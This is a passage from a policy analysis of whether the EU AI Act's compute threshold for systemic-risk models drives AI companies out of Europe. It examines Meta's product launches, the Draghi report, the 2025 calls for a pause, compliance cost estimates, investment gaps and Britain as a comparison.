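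Meta stayed in the EU market after refusing to sign the Code. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document the Act requires, lists the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider of Muse Spark. On the form, Meta gave 8 April 2026, the day it introduced the model, as the date of placement on the EU market, and answered "No" to the question of whether it had signed the Code. Some answers give little detail. For the most relevant web domains that its crawlers visited, Meta only pointed to a general page for developers.

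Muse Spark may well be above the threshold. The summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version that uses 42 billion parameters per token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If the original is the same size and saw all of that data once, its training took at least 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At that size, training on about 40 trillion tokens would cross the threshold. Either way, Meta brought its flagship model to Europe eight months after the duties began, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's warning about deployment.

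European consumers have also been getting Meta's products, usually late. *Meta Rolls Out AI Assistant Across Europe* (2025) described the March 2025 launch of an assistant that Americans had used since 2023. Muse, an agent that can send emails and make purchases for a user, came to the EU on 7 December 2026. It had launched in the United States on 8 September and in Britain in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Britain is outside the AI Act and got the agent only weeks before the EU did, so much of the EU's delay was probably an ordinary staged launch.

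It is less clear whether Europeans can use Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder. Meta offers the model to developers through its own API and said it would power the paid tier of the Muse agent. When the agent launched, Meta had not confirmed European subscription prices.

Meta is not publishing Muse Wonder's weights anywhere, including Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, points out that opening only the weaker model, Muse Spark Open, matches the AI Act's open-source exemption, which does not cover models with systemic risk. The exemption is unlikely to be Meta's reason, though. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited safety and capabilities, and Muse Spark Open's licence has commercial restrictions that probably disqualify the model from the exemption.

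### What these cases mean for the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they want to sell in the EU. She gives five conditions for it:

- The EU market is large enough that companies do not want to lose it.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to adopt stricter rules than other places.
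- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
- Companies find it cheaper to make one product for every market than a separate one for Europe. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

The AI Act largely meets Bradford's fourth condition, which is close to the market-access argument. It is less clear that the Act meets the fifth, which concerns selling a different version in Europe. Apple could switch features off by region and device, and Meta excluded European developers with one paragraph in a use policy, so neither had to build a second product. Strictly, the fifth condition doesn't cover withholding a product entirely, which market size should discourage. But Meta gave Llama away, so excluding Europeans cost it little direct revenue. Excluding them from an agent with paid subscriptions would mean losing subscription revenue, and Meta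 brought that agent to the EU within three months.

The systemic-risk duties are harder to confine to Europe than a feature or a licence. A company that sells the same model in Europe and the United States has one set of weights to protect and one model to test for dangerous capabilities, so it gains little by doing this work only for Europe. To avoid it, the company would have to train a separate model for Europe, at a cost of tens of millions of euros or more, or stay out of the European market. It can, however, send incident reports to the AI Office without doing anything similar elsewhere, and it can launch in Europe last. The Act therefore probably has more influence on how companies test and secure their models worldwide than on when Europeans get them.

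### How withdrawal hurts European developers

Meta developed Llama mainly in the United States, so withholding it moved no research out of Europe. But it disadvantaged European companies that wanted to build on the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a company based outside the EU may build a product on the multimodal Llama models and sell it to European customers. A start-up in Austin can therefore use Llama 4 to compete for business in Berlin, where local start-ups have no licence to build on the model.

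This gives companies an incentive to relocate, which the AI Act mostly avoids doing. Meta allows a company with its principal place of business outside the EU to have developers in a European office work with the models, so the Berlin start-up could qualify by moving its headquarters to the United States without moving its engineers. A European group could also use the models through an affiliate outside the EU, but its EU companies could not take part in development or distribution.

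The damage was probably modest. European developers could use other open-weight models that handle images, including those from Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba, and few would have moved their company to use Llama 4. The damage would be much greater if several leading developers withheld their best models at once and the alternatives were clearly worse. European companies would then have a reason to move even without a rule on where they could train models, and Kaplan's point about firms that build on frontier models would be serious. In Llama's case, however, Meta excluded those firms through its own licence, in a dispute about data protection.

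## The Draghi report and the 2025 calls for a pause

The most influential version of the claim that regulation holds back European technology as a whole came from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. His September 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*, examines why the EU has fallen behind the United States and cites the compute threshold as an example of the problem.

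### What Draghi wrote about the threshold

Draghi discusses the threshold in one sentence, while criticising EU laws that try to prevent possible harm by telling companies in advance how to behave. He writes that the AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above a set amount of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed".

The Draghi report's passage on the threshold is accurate, but it only describes the rule. Some models exceeded the threshold because negotiators wanted it to catch state-of-the-art models. The passage contains no estimate of compliance costs or example of a company that the threshold drove away, and when the report was published in September 2024, the duties would not apply for another eleven months.

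Draghi also concludes that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford the burden of regulation, and that young technology companies "may choose not to operate in the EU at all". But here he is discussing many barriers, including national patent procedures, around 100 technology laws, more than 270 regulators, and limits on the use of data. Much of his complaint is that 27 countries apply rules differently. The compute threshold is a poor example of this because it is the same across the EU and a single body supervises it.

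Draghi's figures are much stronger evidence, but they describe Europe's position in AI, not the threshold's effect. Kroet (2024) reported in *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi* that around 70% of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States. American companies received 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. Of 147 "unicorns" (start-ups that reached a value of more than $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

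Relocation is a real problem for Europe, but the unicorn figures cover companies founded by 2021, when the Commission proposed an AI Act that did not yet regulate general-purpose models. Draghi's main explanation is that companies struggle to grow across a fragmented European market, so ambitious ones look for customers and investors in America. He documents the gap and the departures, but the AI Act's part in them is an inference.

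### The request to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, a month before the general-purpose duties took effect, the heads of more than 40 European companies published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that the executives wanted to postpone both the general-purpose duties and the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026.

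RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists fifty signatories, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the sugar producer Südzucker and four associations. Only one of the fifty, Mistral, appears on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP. A few others, such as Black Forest Labs, train smaller models. The Act matters to most of the rest because they use AI or build it into products, and the high-risk rules apply to those activities.

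The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations" and warned that these endangered both European AI champions and the use of AI across industry. They wanted time to simplify the rules, without rejecting regulation itself. Their concern about timing was fair, because the Code of Practice that was supposed to explain the duties for general-purpose AI models was not yet out.

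The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), adding that the law set the deadlines and the Commission had to enforce it. But he offered to discuss when signatories would have to implement the Code, and pointed to a simplification package due later that year.

Supporters of the Act also wrote letters. On 25 June, more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, urged the Commission to resist lobbying against the general-purpose rules. They argued that several large developers had cut back on transparency and safety testing while their models became more capable, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. On 9 July, *Open letter* (2025), from the digital rights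 network EDRi and others, opposed delaying or reopening the Act and had 52 signatories.

### Which rules the EU delayed

In a speech on 16 September 2025, *One year after the Draghi report*, Draghi called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty". He said the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines "have clarified responsibilities", but he wanted the next stage, the high-risk rules for areas such as health and critical infrastructure, "paused until we better understand the drawbacks".

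He also said that enforcement should judge models after the fact, by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. That is hard to reconcile with a presumption based on training compute, so it would be wrong to count him as a supporter of the threshold. But he did not ask the EU to suspend the duties attached to it.

The EU did roughly what he asked. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), acknowledges that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late technical standards for high-risk systems and delays in setting up national authorities. It moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. The duties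 for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Through lobbying, companies persuaded the EU that part of the Act was unworkable on the original timetable, but that part applies to a hiring tool whether its model took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

### What the systemic-risk duties cost

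Discussions of compliance costs repeatedly cite two figures, €400,000 for an AI system and 17% of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses both to argue that companies have an incentive to get around the Act. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, written before the draft law had any duties for general-purpose models. The 17% is an upper estimate for a different set of rules. Applied to a large training run, it would give a cost that is far too high, because documentation does not grow in proportion to compute.

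The most relevant estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). For a 10^25 FLOP model, it assumes:

- a five-person team spending four months on extra internal evaluations, at San Francisco salaries, for about €483,000;
- outside evaluations for about €138,000;
- documentation and quality management for €360,000.

That adds up to €0.98 million, or 0.42% of an estimated €234 million investment in the model.

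The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules, used the estimate to argue for them. Its estimate was for complying with the Parliament's June 2023 draft, not the final Act. It considered that draft an upper bound, but the estimate has no separate item for protecting a model's weights against theft or for reporting incidents after release. Security could easily cost more than all the listed items combined. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* points out that, according to the Code of Practice, dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

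The denominator also makes the ratio look low, because more than €190 million of the €234 million is for chips and other hardware that a company can reuse for its next model. The Commission estimates that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, which gives a higher ratio. The table uses €30 million as an example and also shows the ratio if The Future Society's estimate is ten times too low.

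| Compliance cost | Share of a €30 million training run | Share of a €234 million investment | Share of the €3 billion Mistral raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| €10 million | 33% | 4.3% | 0.3% |

A cost of €10 million would be painful for a company planning a single €30 million run, and might well persuade it to stay below the threshold. It would matter little to Mistral and even less to Google. The leading developers also bear some of this cost already, because they test their models for dangerous capabilities. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the Code with such voluntary practices. Where a company was already following the practices in the Code, the Act adds mainly paperwork.

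### How far the data protection evidence carries over

Draghi's best evidence that EU digital rules impose costs concerns the GDPR. In his 2025 speech, he said it had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. His source is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng.

They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR took effect. EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms. The economists estimated the 20% from a model of how firms combine data and computation, rather than from observed prices. It is how much more expensive data would have to become to explain the change in behaviour.

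This research design is much better than counting unicorns, and the results partly support the critics. Like the AI Act, the GDPR covers companies that serve people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. It still hit EU firms harder, presumably because more of their customers are in Europe. A rule can therefore put European firms at a disadvantage without giving them any reason to move, and the same could be true of the AI Act.

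The size of the effect does not carry over, though. The GDPR makes each additional set of personal data more expensive to keep, so firms keep less. Under the systemic-risk duties, a developer instead pays most of the cost on crossing 10^25 FLOP and relatively little more for going to 10^26. The duties therefore give a company that has already crossed the threshold little reason to stop there. If they distort decisions, models should bunch just below the threshold.

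The study also measured how firms use data, not whether they moved or whether anyone trained fewer large models. Draghi cited it to argue for reforming the GDPR, and it supports that argument.

### Capital, computing capacity and energy

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from early 2025, was trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 22 times its estimate for Mistral Large 2. Both models were above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the threshold explains very little of the gap between them.

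Computing capacity explains a lot of it. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs. At the same assumed speed as before, and 35% utilisation, that cluster would need about four and a half years to do the computation used to train Grok-3, while 100,000 of the same chips would need two months. The EU is trying to build sites of that size, called gigafactories. Draghi counted plans for at least five in his speech, and Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the Commission now plans seven, for about €30 billion.

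Clusters like that cost billions, and European companies have had much less money to spend. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy*, 34% of the €1.33 trillion in American venture capital between 2020 and 2025 went to AI (about €452 billion), compared with 18% of €252 billion in Europe (about €45 billion). Most of the difference comes from the size of the overall venture capital market. If European investors had also put 34% into AI, the total would have been €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American figure.

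The EU trailed the United States in AI investment before the Act. In 2023, AI companies raised $8 billion in venture capital in the EU and $68 billion in the United States, according to TelecomTalk's *European Union Says Its AI Investment Is Only 4 Percent*. The gap has not closed since, and American companies took 81% of the world's private AI investment in 2025, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*. AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* reports that Europeans already worried in the 1970s and 1980s about falling behind the United States and Japan in technology.

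Draghi argues that investors offer less money in Europe partly because companies there have weaker growth prospects, and that fragmented rules are one reason for this. If so, regulation in the broad sense causes some of the apparent shortage of capital. But his argument is about 27 sets of company law, procurement rules and data protection practices, so the 10^25 threshold would explain at most a small part of the shortage.

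Energy explains less than the gap in electricity prices suggests, at least for a single training run. Draghi says industrial electricity costs more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States. But The Future Society estimates that the energy for a 10^25 FLOP model costs only €0.86 million, slightly less than its estimate for compliance. If the compliance cost is too small to matter, so is the electricity cost of that run.

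Electricity prices matter more for data centres, because they run for years and mostly serve customers. Power can make up 40% of their operating costs, according to Draghi. A European data centre with that share would cut its operating costs by at least a fifth if it paid American power prices. That saving is a real reason to build elsewhere, and unlike the AI Act's duties, it depends entirely on where the data centre is.

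### Britain as a comparison

Britain is a rough test of what might have happened without the threshold. It left the EU before the Commission proposed the Act, its data protection law is nearly identical to the EU's, and it has no comparable compute rule. A British start-up can train a model above 10^25 FLOP and sell it in Britain without taking on the Act's systemic-risk duties.

No independent British company has a model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, while France has Mistral. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the threshold is the main thing holding Europe back.

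Google DeepMind is better evidence for Draghi's point about successful European companies needing American money than for the critics' case against the AI Act. Critics can reasonably cite it, since it is based in London and helps build some of the world's most advanced models. But DeepMind started in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, long before the Act was drafted and while Britain was still in the EU.

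The comparison with Britain is limited evidence because it involves only one country, and British developers that want EU customers have to meet the same duties as everyone else. Britain's smaller home market could also hide some benefit from its lighter rules. A large effect of the threshold should still be visible despite these limits, but no such effect has appeared so far.

### Effects that no relocation count would show

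Critics have a stronger case if they argue that the threshold creates uncertainty, rather than that it makes companies relocate. Suppose an investor in early 2024 was considering a European start-up that would need to cross the threshold in 2026. The law's outline was clear, but nobody knew what the AI Office would accept as an adequate evaluation, or how it would treat a company that got one wrong. The Code, which answered some of these questions, came out about three weeks before the duties applied. Waiting costs an investor little, while money spent on a failed training run can't be recovered, so even a rule that turns out to be cheap to follow can delay a project or send the money elsewhere.

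Some testimony supports this. Two days before the chief executives' letter, a group of European founders and investors asked for a pause until there was legal clarity, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Google signed the Code but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Code and the Act could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. Both the group and Google had an interest in lighter rules, but investors have some knowledge of what deters investment.

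Overlapping laws, which Mistral also complains about, add to the uncertainty because different authorities enforce them. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, adds that the Act has parallel regimes for models and for the systems built on them, while real AI supply chains are more complicated than lawmakers expected. A start-up can struggle to work out which duties apply to it. The combined cost of these laws may be substantial even if each one costs little, which is a problem for any estimate that covers only the AI Act.

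*Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, concludes that rules too onerous for small companies should be dropped for large ones too. That conclusion seems hasty for the compute threshold. Uncertainty about what counts as a good evaluation is a reason to publish clearer guidance, and the AI Office's first decisions should provide some. Removing the duties would end the uncertainty too, but it would also remove whatever safety they provide.

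The Commission reports that AI's share of European venture capital had risen to 27% by 2025, the year the general-purpose duties began, whereas a broad scare among investors would have lowered it. But that figure covers every kind of AI company, and nearly all of them are far below 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold had discouraged investors from backing another company like Mistral, the figure would barely have changed.
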